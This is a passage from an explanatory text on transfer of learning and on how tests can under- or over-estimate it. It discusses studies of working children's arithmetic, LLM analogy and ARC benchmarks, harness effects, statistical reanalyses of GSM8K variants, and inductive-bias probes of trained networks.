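In *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,436 children who had extended practice in arithmetic from working in markets in Kolkata and Delhi. Most of them also went to school. Researchers posing as customers asked for unusual quantities of two goods. A child selling 800 g of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kg of onions at 15 rupees a kilogram has to work out that the total is 16 + 21 = 37 rupees and that the change from a 200-rupee note is 163 rupees.

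Each of the 201 children in Kolkata served three such customers. Between 95% and 98% got each purchase right within two tries, and most worked it out in their heads. The researchers then identified themselves and gave the children sums like those they had met at school. Only 54% could subtract one two-digit number from another, and 32% could divide a three-digit number by a single digit. Reading sums aloud instead of showing them didn't help; 43% succeeded at subtraction and 3% at division. The 400 children in the first Delhi survey did just as well at their stalls, but only 15% could do the written division.

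The comparison group was 471 children from nearby schools who had no experience of selling. In Delhi, 56% of the first 200 could do the written division. Yet when they sold plastic goods for plastic money in a pretend market, they got only 51% to 69% of the purchases right, even with pen and paper and no time limit. In a later group, which had no paper and limited time, only 10% gave the right change.

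The widest gap was on a problem about a boy who takes 200 rupees to the market and buys 450 g of peas at 100 rupees a kilogram and 200 g of tomatoes at 90. The peas cost 45 rupees and the tomatoes 18, so he has 137 left. Without paper, 36% of working children got this right at the first attempt, compared with 1% of schoolchildren. When some of those who had failed got a second try and a hint to break the problem into steps and round the numbers, the success rates reached 50% and 5%.

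Banerjee and colleagues checked several explanations for the difference:

- Memory. The children might have known common prices by heart, which is why the customers asked for odd quantities. When the researchers also made up a new price for something a Delhi child was selling, 88% got the cost right, against 96% at the usual price. With a second item the figure fell to 69%, so new prices and extra steps did cause some errors.
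- Help. In Delhi, only 2% of the children got help from others at the stall, and one used a calculator.
- Stakes. A mistake at the stall costs money, and a mistake on a survey doesn't. The researchers offered some working children 10 rupees for each correct answer and some schoolchildren tokens that they could exchange for gifts. Neither group did significantly better than children without these rewards.
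- Stress. Some children got market problems before the abstract ones, some got encouragement, and some got both. Children who only had the market problems first reported significantly less stress, but no group did better at abstract subtraction.
- Familiarity. Vishal's shopping is a word problem, which schoolchildren know from class, about something that working children do every day. It should have been familiar to both groups.

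### Recognition or method?

The children's results could have the same cause as the failures on the radiation problem. A girl who can work out the change from 200 rupees might not recognise that a subtraction sum on paper calls for the same skill. If so, telling her should help. Banerjee and colleagues suggested to working children that they treat an abstract sum as a market transaction, and accuracy changed by −2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −9 to 5). A hint to use rounding changed it by 1 point (−6 to 7). Gick and Holyoak's hint, by contrast, had raised success from 20% to 92%. A suggestion made mid-survey may be too little to change a habit from years of schooling, but these results still count against the explanation that the children simply didn't recognise the problem.

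Banerjee and colleagues think that the working children had two sets of methods and that school sums prompted the wrong one. At the stall, many of them split up awkward calculations, turning 11 × 43 into 10 × 43 plus 43. As the problems moved further from their daily work, more of them switched to written procedures that they had never mastered. In Delhi, 4% of the children used pen and paper for a made-up sale of their own goods, 29% when there was a second item, 41% when the goods also came in unfamiliar units, and 58% for sums with no setting.

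The setting probably accounts for less of the gap than the division scores suggest. When the researchers used the same numbers in both kinds of question, and only addition and multiplication, working children got 72% right with a concrete setting and 64% without. A vegetable seller often adds and multiplies but has little use for long division with a remainder, so some children who failed at division may have had no method to transfer. Subtraction is a fairer comparison because sellers give change, but they can find the change without subtracting, by counting up from the price to the value of the note.

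The schoolchildren's 1% on Vishal's shopping has a more straightforward explanation, which is that their methods depended heavily on paper. The earlier group of schoolchildren in Delhi had got 96% of made-up market purchases right when paper was available, and most had used it, so they could evidently recognise what to calculate. But many schoolchildren multiplied by writing out long additions, and some drew tally marks and counted them. Such methods are nearly useless without paper, so the 1% is poor evidence that the schoolchildren didn't recognise the problem.

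Nobody assigned children to markets or classrooms at random, so the groups may differ in ways unrelated to what they learned there. Comparing working children with one another avoids some of this difficulty. Those who still went to school did almost twice as well on abstract problems as those who had left, but no better on Vishal's shopping (the estimated difference was −2 points, with an interval from −12 to 8). There is little sign that they used what they learned at school on a market problem.

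### Solving a puzzle without understanding it

A person may solve a problem without learning anything they can transfer to another. Ross and Ormerod tested this with a puzzle in which the player lays out four kings, four queens and four jacks so that every row and column containing any cards has exactly one of each. Each row holds three cards, so the twelve cards need four rows. If those rows fill only three columns, each column has four cards, one too many. The player has to realise that the grid can have gaps.

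K Q J –  
Q J – K  
J – K Q  
– K Q J

Another version adds four blank cards as guides, which go where the gaps would be. A player can solve it by treating the blanks as a fourth kind of card and putting one in each row and column, without realising that gaps are allowed.

Participants had five minutes for each version, with five minutes of word puzzles in between. Of those who started with the blanks, 36% solved the puzzle. When this group then tried it without blanks, 35% solved it, not significantly more than the 30% among those who started without them. The opposite order did help, with 57% solving the version with blanks after trying the one without.

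Some people solved the version with blanks and then failed the one without. They had seen the same cards and rules a few minutes earlier, so they can hardly have missed the connection. During the second puzzle they reopened the instructions 6.4 times on average, compared with about 0.2 times for people who solved both. Ross and Ormerod conclude that these people had solved the first puzzle without understanding it. If so, they had a shortcut that works only when there are four kinds of card to place.

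The results are weaker evidence than this account makes them sound. People who solved the second puzzle stopped after less than three minutes on average, whereas those who failed had the full five minutes to look at the instructions. Those who failed may also have looked because they were stuck and hoped to find a clue. Ross and Ormerod don't report how many people solved the first version and failed the second, and nobody showed that pattern when the version without blanks came first. They also report recruiting 120 people, but their breakdown by gender adds up to 219. Still, the solution rates give no sign that practice with the blank cards taught people to leave gaps.

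### How rare is transfer?

Detterman (1993), in *The Case for the Prosecution*, argued that people seldom transfer what they have learned, and wrote that almost all reviewers of the research agree. The radiation experiments give this claim some support. Fewer than half the students used a story they had just read unless someone told them to, and outside the laboratory there is usually nobody to tell them.

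The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the psychologist Emmanuel Sander reply in *Surfaces and Essences* (2013) that participants in such experiments barely know the source problem. A student who read a story about a general a few minutes ago remembers it only superficially. In daily life, people constantly draw analogies from things they have known for years. On this view, the experiments measure how well people use something they have hardly learned.

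Bassok and Holyoak's algebra students fit this reply. They studied a topic until they had mastered it, and the next day they used it in another subject without a hint. But the physics students had studied just as thoroughly, and five of the six transferred nothing. The children in Kolkata and Delhi had used arithmetic at work day after day, but this helped them only to a limited extent with school sums. Transfer therefore depends not only on how well a person knows the source, but also on whether they learned the method as one for any steadily increasing quantity or as one for moving bodies.

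The disagreement is partly about what counts as transfer. Someone who has learned arithmetic progressions and sees a problem about a jet as another one is transferring a solution, but so easily that neither she nor a researcher may think of it as an analogy. Studies that look for transfer between distant subjects, such as from a fortress problem to a tumour problem, leave out most such cases. They can also miss learning that isn't enough for someone to solve a problem unaided but still helps her learn the next topic faster. Some psychologists call this preparation for future learning.

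## When the learner cannot carry out the solution, or the test is faulty

The schoolchildren in Delhi could evidently work out what to calculate in a market sale, but many needed paper to do the calculation. A learner can recognise a problem and know how to solve it, but still give a wrong answer because she can't carry out one of the steps. She can also get a low mark through bad luck, or because the question has no right answer.

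Large language models, which learn to predict text and can answer written questions, provide examples of all these cases. An experimenter can give the same model a calculator, a longer memory, or a picture instead of text while changing nothing else, which is much harder to do with a child or a crow. Newer models have replaced most of those described here, so the scores reported here do not indicate what current models can do.

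### Letter strings in a shuffled alphabet

If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people say i j k m. Hofstadter proposed puzzles like this in the 1980s to study analogy without requiring much knowledge. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave them to 57 students and to GPT-3, an OpenAI model. GPT-3 did better than the average student on most types of problem. Webb and his colleagues concluded that it could reason by analogy without any training on such problems.

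Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, doubted that the problems were new to GPT-3, because a number of web pages discuss them. They tried the puzzles again with a shuffled alphabet, which they included in the question:

Letters 1 to 13: x y l k w b f z t n j r q  
Letters 14 to 26: a h v g m u o p d i c s e

They also used steps of two letters instead of one. For example, if q a h v changes to q a h m, what should k w b f change to? In the shuffled alphabet, g comes after v and m comes after g, so the last letter moved forward two places. The letter two places after f is t, so the answer is k w b t.

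The 121 students who took part did about as well on these problems as on ordinary ones, although Webb had expected people to find them much harder. GPT-3 got fewer than one in ten right on four of the six types. The exceptions were removing a repeated letter and sorting letters into order, neither of which requires a letter that isn't already in the string. Whatever GPT-3 did with the ordinary alphabet mostly didn't carry over to a new one, but the scores don't show which step went wrong.

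*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) varied the change more gradually, moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet or replacing the letters with symbols. On the simplest problems, people averaged 75% over all the alphabets, GPT-3 49% and the later GPT-4 45%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models got worse as the alphabet became less familiar. On harder problems, both people and models did badly.

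Lewis and Mitchell checked whether the models could read the new alphabets by asking them which letter came before or after a given one. Where the letters had moved, GPT-4 named the next letter correctly every time and the previous letter 97% of the time. It therefore seems unlikely that GPT-4 failed the analogies because it couldn't follow the alphabet.

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) replied that the shuffled alphabet also required a different skill, counting. They argued that a solver has to work out each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, and that language models of the time were bad at counting. They tested this with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run short programs. Nobody told it to use positions, but on the problem above, its program found that v is the 16th letter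 and m the 18th. It then added two to the position of f, which is 7th, and looked up the 9th letter, t.

GPT-4 did about as well as people when it could run code, but got 21.7% right when it couldn't. The version that could run code got 22.5% when the experimenters told it not to, so other differences between the two versions can't explain the improvement. Reasoning in words before answering also helped, but less. When Webb and colleagues asked GPT-4 how far apart two letters were, it was right only 10.8% of the time, although the letters were never more than two places apart.

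GPT-4 might have been trained on Hodel and West's problems, which were already public. In an earlier version of their paper, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) therefore tried a second shuffled alphabet, and GPT-4 with code did almost as well on it. They also report that GPT-4 got nine out of ten problems wrong when the sequence had to be extended by a letter two places on. In those nine, it ran no code to measure the gap and answered as if it were one.

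Given these results, GPT-4's low score without code is poor evidence that it couldn't find the rule. Lewis and Mitchell disagree that the problems require counting, because a person can see that one letter lies between v and m, and then skip one letter after f, without knowing that f is 7th. They add that Hofstadter and Mitchell designed the puzzles to involve no arithmetic. By that standard, the version with code turned a puzzle about order into one about numbers and solved that. Webb and colleagues answer that people also solve unfamiliar problems by turning them into familiar ones. The two sides disagree partly about what the intended solution is, and another experiment of the same kind won't settle that.

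Difficulty with counting also explains some of the failures better than others. A problem with a step of one letter requires only the next or previous letter, which GPT-4 could usually name. In the 2024 version of the experiment, even with code, it failed all 20 problems that required repairing a faulty sequence and 14 of the 20 that required sorting one. Many of these wrong answers followed another rule that fitted the example. For instance, sorting x k l y w by the shuffled alphabet gives x y l k w, but so does swapping the second and fourth letters. Applied to h r q a j, sorting gives j r q a h, which is the only answer marked correct, while swapping gives h a q r j.

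Another of Lewis and Mitchell's results is hard to attribute to trouble with counting. In a digit matrix, the solver fills in the missing number in a grid such as 2 2 2, 5 5 5, 6 6 _. Webb and his colleagues had always left the last position blank. When Lewis and Mitchell put the blank elsewhere, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's didn't fall. GPT-4 correctly identified where the blank was in nine out of nine trials. Continuing a pattern may be easier for a model that predicts text than filling a hole in the middle of one, and if so, GPT-4's earlier score depended on the format.

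Scoring each letter separately can help locate a failure. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) did this for small models and the ordinary alphabet. One rule moved the first letter back, so that b c d became a c d. After two worked examples, the model Gemma always got the unchanged third letter right, but it got the first letter right only 23.6% of the time. It clearly had trouble with the letter that had to change, but we can't tell whether it missed the rule or found it and couldn't name the previous letter. A tester could check this by asking for the previous letter by itself, as Lewis and Mitchell did.

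### The rule and the grid

A tester can also ask the solver for the rule. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) did this with ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about simple ideas such as above and below, or same and different. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to make the same change to a new grid. People, who saw the grids as pictures, got 73% right on the first attempt.

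The models received each grid either as rows of numbers, with one number for each colour, or as an image. With numbers, OpenAI's o3 got 77.1% right, slightly more than people did. Beger and colleagues then judged whether each rule was the one the puzzle's designers had intended. The table gives the results for models that could run code. Without code, o3 did slightly better on numbers and much worse on images.

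| | Right grids, numbers (%) | Of these, unintended or wrong rule (%) | Right grids, images (%) | Intended rule, images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | about 27 | 29.2 | 40.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | about 19 | 6.9 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | about 27 | 5.8 | 23.5 |

For people, the share of right answers with an unintended or wrong rule was about 7%.

In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to take the second smallest of the numbers that occurred least often. This fitted the examples and gave the right answer, but only because of how the designers happened to number the colours. In another puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom shapes. Gemini sorted the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removed the first two. This also fitted the examples but gave the wrong grid, so scoring the answers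 revealed Gemini's shortcut but not Claude's.

With images, the scores understated how often the models found the intended rule. All three stated it more often than they produced the right grid. They often misjudged how many rows and columns a picture had, which would make the answer wrong even if the rule was right. Running code raised o3's score on images from 5.6% to 29.2%, and the models often used code to process the pictures. Much of the failure therefore came from reading the grid or producing a new one. But o3 still stated the intended rule in only 40% of the puzzles, so these difficulties don't account for all of the failure.

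A model may not have used the rule it stated, but Beger and colleagues found that the grid matched the stated rule in over 90% of the cases they examined. Classifying the rules also took judgment, and pairs of people who independently classified the same rules agreed 85% of the time.

The figure of 7% for people is uncertain because the experimenters had collected no rules for wrong answers, and about 19% of the rules for right answers were missing or too unclear to classify. If people had used unintended rules in all of those cases, the human share would be 26%, close to o3's 27%. That is very unlikely, but the true difference could be smaller than the reported one. People also saw pictures, and nobody has tested whether they would use tricks with the colour numbers if they saw tables instead. Beger and colleagues accept this. They object to treating a high score on the tables as proof of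 humanlike abstraction, and o3's rules are enough to support that objection.

Beger and colleagues ran each model three times on 48 of the puzzles. Each model's overall rates hardly changed between runs, but its rule for a given puzzle fell into the same category all three times in only 54% to 56% of cases. A model that uses a shortcut in one run may find the intended rule in another, so a single run is weak evidence about a particular puzzle. They didn't test newer models, or o3 at its highest effort.

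### Two scores on the same day

Memory can matter as much as eyesight. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same games.

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It shows the model the game, sends the model's moves back to the game, and determines how much of its own history the model can see. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward any notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it gets too long.

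| Reasoning effort | Standard (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, but the gap between the Provider Adapter and the Standard harness is large at every setting. Effort made little difference with the Provider Adapter, but Astra usually did better at higher effort settings with the Standard harness, perhaps because it had to reconstruct more of its earlier thinking at each move.

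OpenAI had already complained about this in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026). The official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move, and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the record instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support OpenAI's explanation.

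Astra's 62.7% is therefore poor evidence that it couldn't work out the remaining games, and its 99.9% doesn't show that it could solve them all from its own notes. ARC Prize reports both scores because they measure different things. It thinks a truly general AI should be able to succeed with the Standard harness, and on that view choosing what to write down is part of the ability being tested. For a tester who only wants to know whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game, having to choose what to write down is an added demand.

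Models should be compared on the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people, including TNW's own reporters, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The lower score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra got 62.7%, still a very large improvement.

### Reworded sums

GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic word problems. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh and colleagues, took 100 of them and made 50 new versions of that smaller set by changing details such as names and numbers. A model that can work out how many apples Anna has left should also manage if Anna becomes Ben and 12 apples become 15. Most models scored lower on the new versions, which looks like a failure to transfer between problems with the same structure.

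To check that the drop wasn't luck, Mirzadeh and colleagues compared each model's 50 new scores with its original score, using a test that treats the original score as exact. It isn't exact, because it comes from only 100 questions. Suppose that a model answers 80% of such questions correctly in the long run. The standard error of its score on 100 questions is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04

or 4 percentage points, so it could easily have scored 84% on the originals. Its average over 50 new sets would be much closer to 80%. If we treat 84% as exact, the new scores look clearly lower. If we allow for error in both figures, the difference is only about one standard error, which is unremarkable.

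Ivanova and colleagues made this objection in 2025 and proposed a test that allows for error on both sides. Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that extensive statistical testing would add little to their main point. But without an adequate test, we can't know which drops need explaining.

A better comparison matches each question with its own rewordings. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) reanalysed 20 models using a mixed model, a regression that can allow for some questions being harder than others. Eight of the 20 showed a statistically significant difference between the original and reworded questions. If rewording made no difference to any of them, we would expect about one to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, so chance doesn't explain the whole pattern, though it may explain the results of many individual models.

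For five of those eight models, the difference was no longer significant under any of four other ways of presenting the questions. The other three, phi-2, gemma-2b and Phi-3.5-mini, still showed a significant difference under one or two of the four. A result that isn't significant doesn't prove there was no drop. But a model that lacked the method should have trouble with reworded sums however the tester presents them, so a drop that depends on the presentation is weak evidence that the model lacked the method.

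*GSM-SEM* (2026) tested somewhat newer models with new variants of GSM8K questions. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by 2.8% and Grok 3's by 1.1%, but only GPT-4.1's drop was statistically significant. When the researchers filtered the variants most strictly, the drops rose to 12.2% and 14.0%, and both were significant. However, the variants are meant to differ from the originals in meaning as well as wording, so some may be harder. To find out, a tester could give both versions to people who had seen neither.

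### A river that six couples cannot cross

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. It used puzzles that a tester can gradually make longer. One was Jealous Husbands, with actors and their agents in place of the wives and husbands. In the larger versions the boat held three people, and no model solved a version with more than five pairs.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) pointed out that nobody else could have solved these puzzles. The reason is easiest to see in Missionaries and Cannibals. Whenever there are missionaries on both banks, each bank must have equal numbers of missionaries and cannibals, since otherwise the cannibals would outnumber the missionaries on one bank.

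Suppose there are six missionaries and six cannibals, and three cannibals have already crossed. Three missionaries can now row over to join them, leaving three of each behind. If the same three missionaries bring the boat back, nothing has changed. Otherwise one missionary and one cannibal must bring it back, because two of each won't fit in the boat. There are then four missionaries on the first bank, too many for one trip. If one missionary and one cannibal cross, another such pair has to row back, so the group never gets any further.

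Five missionaries and five cannibals can cross. When three missionaries row over, two stay behind. One missionary then rows back with a cannibal, which makes three missionaries on the starting bank, and those three can cross together.

Any solution to the actors and agents puzzle, or to the wives and husbands one, would also solve Missionaries and Cannibals. Six pairs can't cross in a boat for three in Missionaries and Cannibals, so they can't in the other two puzzles either. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in general a boat for three can get up to five pairs across, and a boat for four can get any number across. The automatic marker scored every attempt at the impossible versions as a failure, so a model that correctly said there was no solution would have got the same zero as one that wrote nonsense.

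In response, *The Illusion of Thinking* now considers only versions with fewer than six pairs. It reports that most of the models' performance had already collapsed at three pairs, where 11 moves are enough, so this part of the claim still holds. The impossible versions made the failure look more extensive but added no evidence for it.

The remaining failures are harder to interpret. On two of the puzzles, the researchers gave the models an explicit solution procedure, and the models still failed at about the same length as without it. *The Illusion of Thinking* treats this as evidence that the models had trouble executing logical steps. If so, the failures don't show that the models lacked a solution, because they had been given one.

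Long answers also leave more room for slips. The Tower of Hanoi takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves with n discs, so ten discs take 1,023. If a model writes each token, a word or part of a word, correctly with probability p, and never corrects a mistake, the probability that it writes T tokens without an error is

P(all correct) = pᵀ

The *Comment* calculates that a 10,000-token answer has about a 37% chance of being flawless at 99.99% accuracy per token, and less than a one in 20,000 chance at 99.9%. These figures are probably too low, because they assume that models never correct themselves, an assumption the *Comment* itself rejects. Occasional slips of this kind also can't explain why a model regularly fails a river crossing of 11 moves.

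### Ruling out the other causes

The controls in the table make a test fairer to learners who have the solution, or show that they failed for some reason other than lacking it. The first row is for learners who don't recognise the problem, as many students didn't when given the radiation problem.

| Possible cause | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The learner doesn't recognise the problem | The general's story and the tumour | Say that the earlier solution applies |
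| The new problem needs an added skill | Counting places in a shuffled alphabet | Test that skill separately, or supply a tool for it |
| The learner can't read the problem | Misjudging the size of a grid in a picture | Present the same problem in another form |
| The learner can't produce the answer | Slips in a long list of moves | Ask for the rule as well, and include cases with short answers |
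| The learner loses track of earlier work | Discarding a model's reasoning after every move | Preserve the record and keep everything else the same |
| The drop is due to chance | A lucky score on 100 original questions | Use many matched pairs, and allow for error in both scores |
| The test is faulty | Six pairs and a boat for three | Solve every case before using it, and check the marking |

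## Testing by how the next task is learned

Hints, tools and saved notes make it easier for a learner to show a solution it already has. A tester can also give the learner new material and measure how well the learner uses it. Someone whose earlier work taught them how the ideas in a subject are related should be able to do more with a little new information than someone who memorised answers.

### Harlow's monkeys

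The psychologist Harry Harlow tested monkeys in this way in 1949. Medin (1972) calls this the first experiment designed specifically to study transfer between problems in monkeys. Harlow's monkeys worked through 344 problems, each with a new pair of objects. Within each problem, food was always under the same object, and the monkey had several chances to choose it.

On the early problems, the monkeys improved gradually from trial to trial. By the end of the series, they usually chose correctly from the second trial of a new problem. A monkey can do this with a simple rule: pick the first object again if it had food under it, and otherwise switch. Harlow called this new ability a learning set.

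Monkeys can only guess on the first trial of each problem, because nothing about two new objects shows which one hides the food. As Medin points out, they can't improve on that trial, which only gives them information. A tester who scored only first trials would have found no difference between a monkey that had done 343 problems and a beginner. Experience improved only how the monkeys used the first trial's result.

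### Preparation for future learning

*Rethinking Transfer* (Bransford and Schwartz, 1999) argues that the usual tests of students have the same blind spot. Bransford and Schwartz call these tests "sequestered problem solving" because experimenters keep people away from books, colleagues and second attempts, much as a court shields a jury from outside influence. Employers expect a new recruit to learn the job, even if she doesn't know everything when she starts. Bransford and Schwartz therefore want testers to measure "preparation for future learning" as well.

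In one study, fifth-graders and college students wrote plans for saving a state's bald eagles from extinction. None of them had studied the subject, and both groups' plans were badly inadequate. For example, no college student mentioned that chicks may imprint on the people who feed them. The experimenters also asked both groups what they would want to find out before making a plan. The fifth-graders tended to ask about individual eagles, for example how big they are and what they eat. The college students were much more likely to ask about predators and the kind of ecosystem eagles need.

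Bransford and Schwartz take the better questions as a sign that the college students' education had prepared them to learn about eagles. This is plausible, but neither group went on to study eagles, so the experiment doesn't show that the college students would have learned faster.

Another of their experiments did include a chance to learn. Some college students looked for patterns in simplified results from classic memory experiments, while others summarised a textbook chapter about the same experiments. Both groups then heard a lecture. The students who had looked for patterns were later much better at predicting the results of a new experiment. A third group, which spent extra time on the patterns instead of hearing the lecture, did very poorly. Looking for patterns was therefore useful mainly as preparation for the lecture. No group summarised the chapter and skipped the lecture, so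 we can't tell how much the lecture helped students who had read the chapter.

In 2004 Daniel Schwartz and Taylor Martin reported a more complete design with ninth-graders who were learning statistics. The students had to compare scores from different distributions. Suppose Ann scores 80 on a history test and Ben scores 85 on a chemistry test, and the average on both tests is 70. The standard deviation, a measure of how far scores typically lie from the average, is 5 in history and 15 in chemistry. Then

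Ann: (80 − 70) / 5 = 2  
Ben: (85 − 70) / 15 = 1

Ann is two standard deviations above average and Ben only one, so Ann did better relative to her class.

One group of students tried to invent their own way of making such comparisons. Another group worked with the same data but learned and practised a standard graphical method. Everyone later took a test with a hard problem of this type near the end. One version of the test also had a worked example in the middle, from which students could learn to solve the hard problem.

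The two groups did equally well on the hard problem without the worked example, but with it, the students who had tried to invent a method did better. Psychologists call this a double transfer design, because a student has to use the earlier lesson to learn from the example, and then use the example to solve the problem. If Schwartz and Martin had used only the version without the example, they would have concluded that how the students had been taught made no difference.

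Students' inventions are often wrong, but a wrong formula can help them see what a correct one must do. In a related exercise that Bransford and Schwartz describe, students look for a number that measures how spread out a set is. They start with {2, 4, 6, 8, 10} and {4, 5, 6, 7, 8}. Many use the range, the largest number minus the smallest, which gives 8 and 4. They then compare the first set with {2, 2, 10, 10}. The range is 8 for both, but the standard deviations are about 2.8 and 4, because every number in the new set is far from the average of 6. A student who has seen the range fail is more likely to notice that the standard formula uses every number's distance from the average.

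Even a test of learning can underestimate transfer if it stops too early. Singley and Anderson studied transfer between text editors and found much more of it on people's second day with a new editor than on their first.

### The inductive bias probe

An experimenter can easily see how the same neural network would learn each of a hundred new tasks, by training a fresh copy on each one. This isn't possible with a person, because learning the first task changes them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained copies in this way to study networks that had learned to predict the next item in a sequence.

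Any small set of examples fits many rules, as the quus example showed for addition, so a learner must have an inductive bias, a tendency to extend the examples in some ways rather than others. Vafa and colleagues use a network's inductive bias to infer whether it has a particular world model, meaning a representation of the underlying state that determines the observations in a domain. A network with that world model should tend to learn new tasks as functions of the state.

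In one example, a counter starts at position 1 on a line of three positions. Each move takes it right (R), takes it left (L) or leaves it where it is (S). The network receives only the list of moves. Both R and RRL lead to position 2, while RR leads to position 3.

To make a new task, the experimenter labels each position 0 or 1 by tossing a coin. Every list of moves gets the label of the position it leads to. The experimenter retrains a copy of the network on a small sample of labelled lists, then tests it on others. If position 2 is labelled 1 and the sample includes R, a network that keeps track of position should also label RRL 1, because both lists lead to position 2. The experimenter then repeats this with new coin tosses and a fresh copy of the network.

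Write φ(x) for the position that a list x leads to, and m(x) for the label that a retrained copy gives it. The probe has two measures, which average over many tasks and pairs of lists:

R-IB = P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′))  
D-IB = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

R-IB, the inductive bias towards respecting state, is how often a learner gives the same label to two lists that lead to the same position. D-IB, the inductive bias towards distinguishing state, is how often it gives different labels to two lists that lead to different positions. The table gives both values for four imaginary learners, assuming each sample covers all three positions and lists end at each position equally often.

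| Learner | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks the position | 1 | 1/2 |
| Treats positions 2 and 3 as one | 1 | 1/3 |
| Memorises the sample and guesses on new lists | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always answers 0 | 1 | 0 |

Even the first learner has a D-IB of only 1/2, because the coins for two positions match half the time. The second learner gives lists leading to positions 1 and 2 the same label half the time. The same is true of positions 1 and 3, but lists leading to 2 and 3 always get the same label. The chance of a match is therefore (1/2 + 1/2 + 1)/3 = 2/3, so the D-IB is 1/3. The learner that always answers 0 has a perfect R-IB, so neither measure is enough by itself.

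Vafa and colleagues used 100 tasks with 100 examples each. They rescaled the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. On a line of five positions, every network they had trained always predicted a legal next move. But the transformer, the design behind most current language models, scored only 0.48 for R-IB and 0.68 for D-IB. An older design, the LSTM, scored best, with 0.78 and 0.92.

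Scores were high on short lines and fell as the lines got longer. Part of the reason may be that each position on a line of three has a different set of legal moves. The counter can only go right from 1, either way from 2, and only left from 3. On a line of five, the three middle positions allow the same moves, so a network can name a legal next move without distinguishing them.

### Othello and taxi routes

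In Othello, two players take turns placing tiles on an 8 × 8 board. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on 20 million games, each written as a list of the squares played. The networks' top prediction for the next move was legal about 90% of the time, although the training data didn't show the board.

The experimenters tested whether the networks used the board when they learned something new. In a random sample of games, two games that reach the same board have nearly always used the same squares in a different order, so a network could recognise such pairs just by comparing the squares. To remove this shortcut, the experimenters used openings that all contained the same ten moves in different orders, so the list of squares couldn't distinguish one complete opening from another.

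Training on Othello left the transformer's R-IB at about 0.70 and lowered its D-IB from 0.84 to 0.62. This means it became more likely to treat different boards alike, and no better at treating identical boards alike. D-IB also fell for the other four designs, but their R-IB rose, so they had learned something useful about the board.

The networks seem to have learned more about legal moves than about the position of every tile. When Vafa and colleagues retrained a network to draw the board, it often got some tiles wrong, but the legal moves on its board frequently matched those on the real one. In the probe, all five designs were more likely to give two different boards the same label if the boards allowed the same moves. Training a network only to predict moves does little to make it distinguish such boards. A new task, such as working out which player has more tiles, would require it to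 distinguish them, and networks with better scores on the probe learned tasks like this better.

In 2024, Vafa and four co-authors published a similar result about taxi routes in New York. They trained transformers on lists of turns, and the networks learned to give directions that nearly always followed real streets. When the researchers forced detours, many routes went wrong. The street map implied by the networks' directions also contained roads that don't exist. A driver who knows the city can work out a new route from wherever a detour leaves her, so detours are a good way to test whether someone has only learned common sequences of turns.

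### Planets without gravity

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, which let astronomers predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force that also applies to problems unrelated to planets. The force between two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r is proportional to m₁m₂/r². Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn anything like Newton's law.

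They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the planets' positions, about 20 billion tokens in total. Its predictions on new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

For the probe, the researchers retrained copies of the model on 100 small tasks whose answers were simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. In Newtonian mechanics, these quantities make up the state, which determines what happens next. The copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

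Vafa and colleagues then retrained the network to predict the force on a planet. They used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, and ran it on the network's predictions for five samples of solar systems. It found a different formula each time. Three of them were:

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁))  
F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)  
F ∝ cos(cos(e^m₂))

The first and third don't include distance. When the predictions came from a learner with direct access to the state, the program found Newton's law every time.

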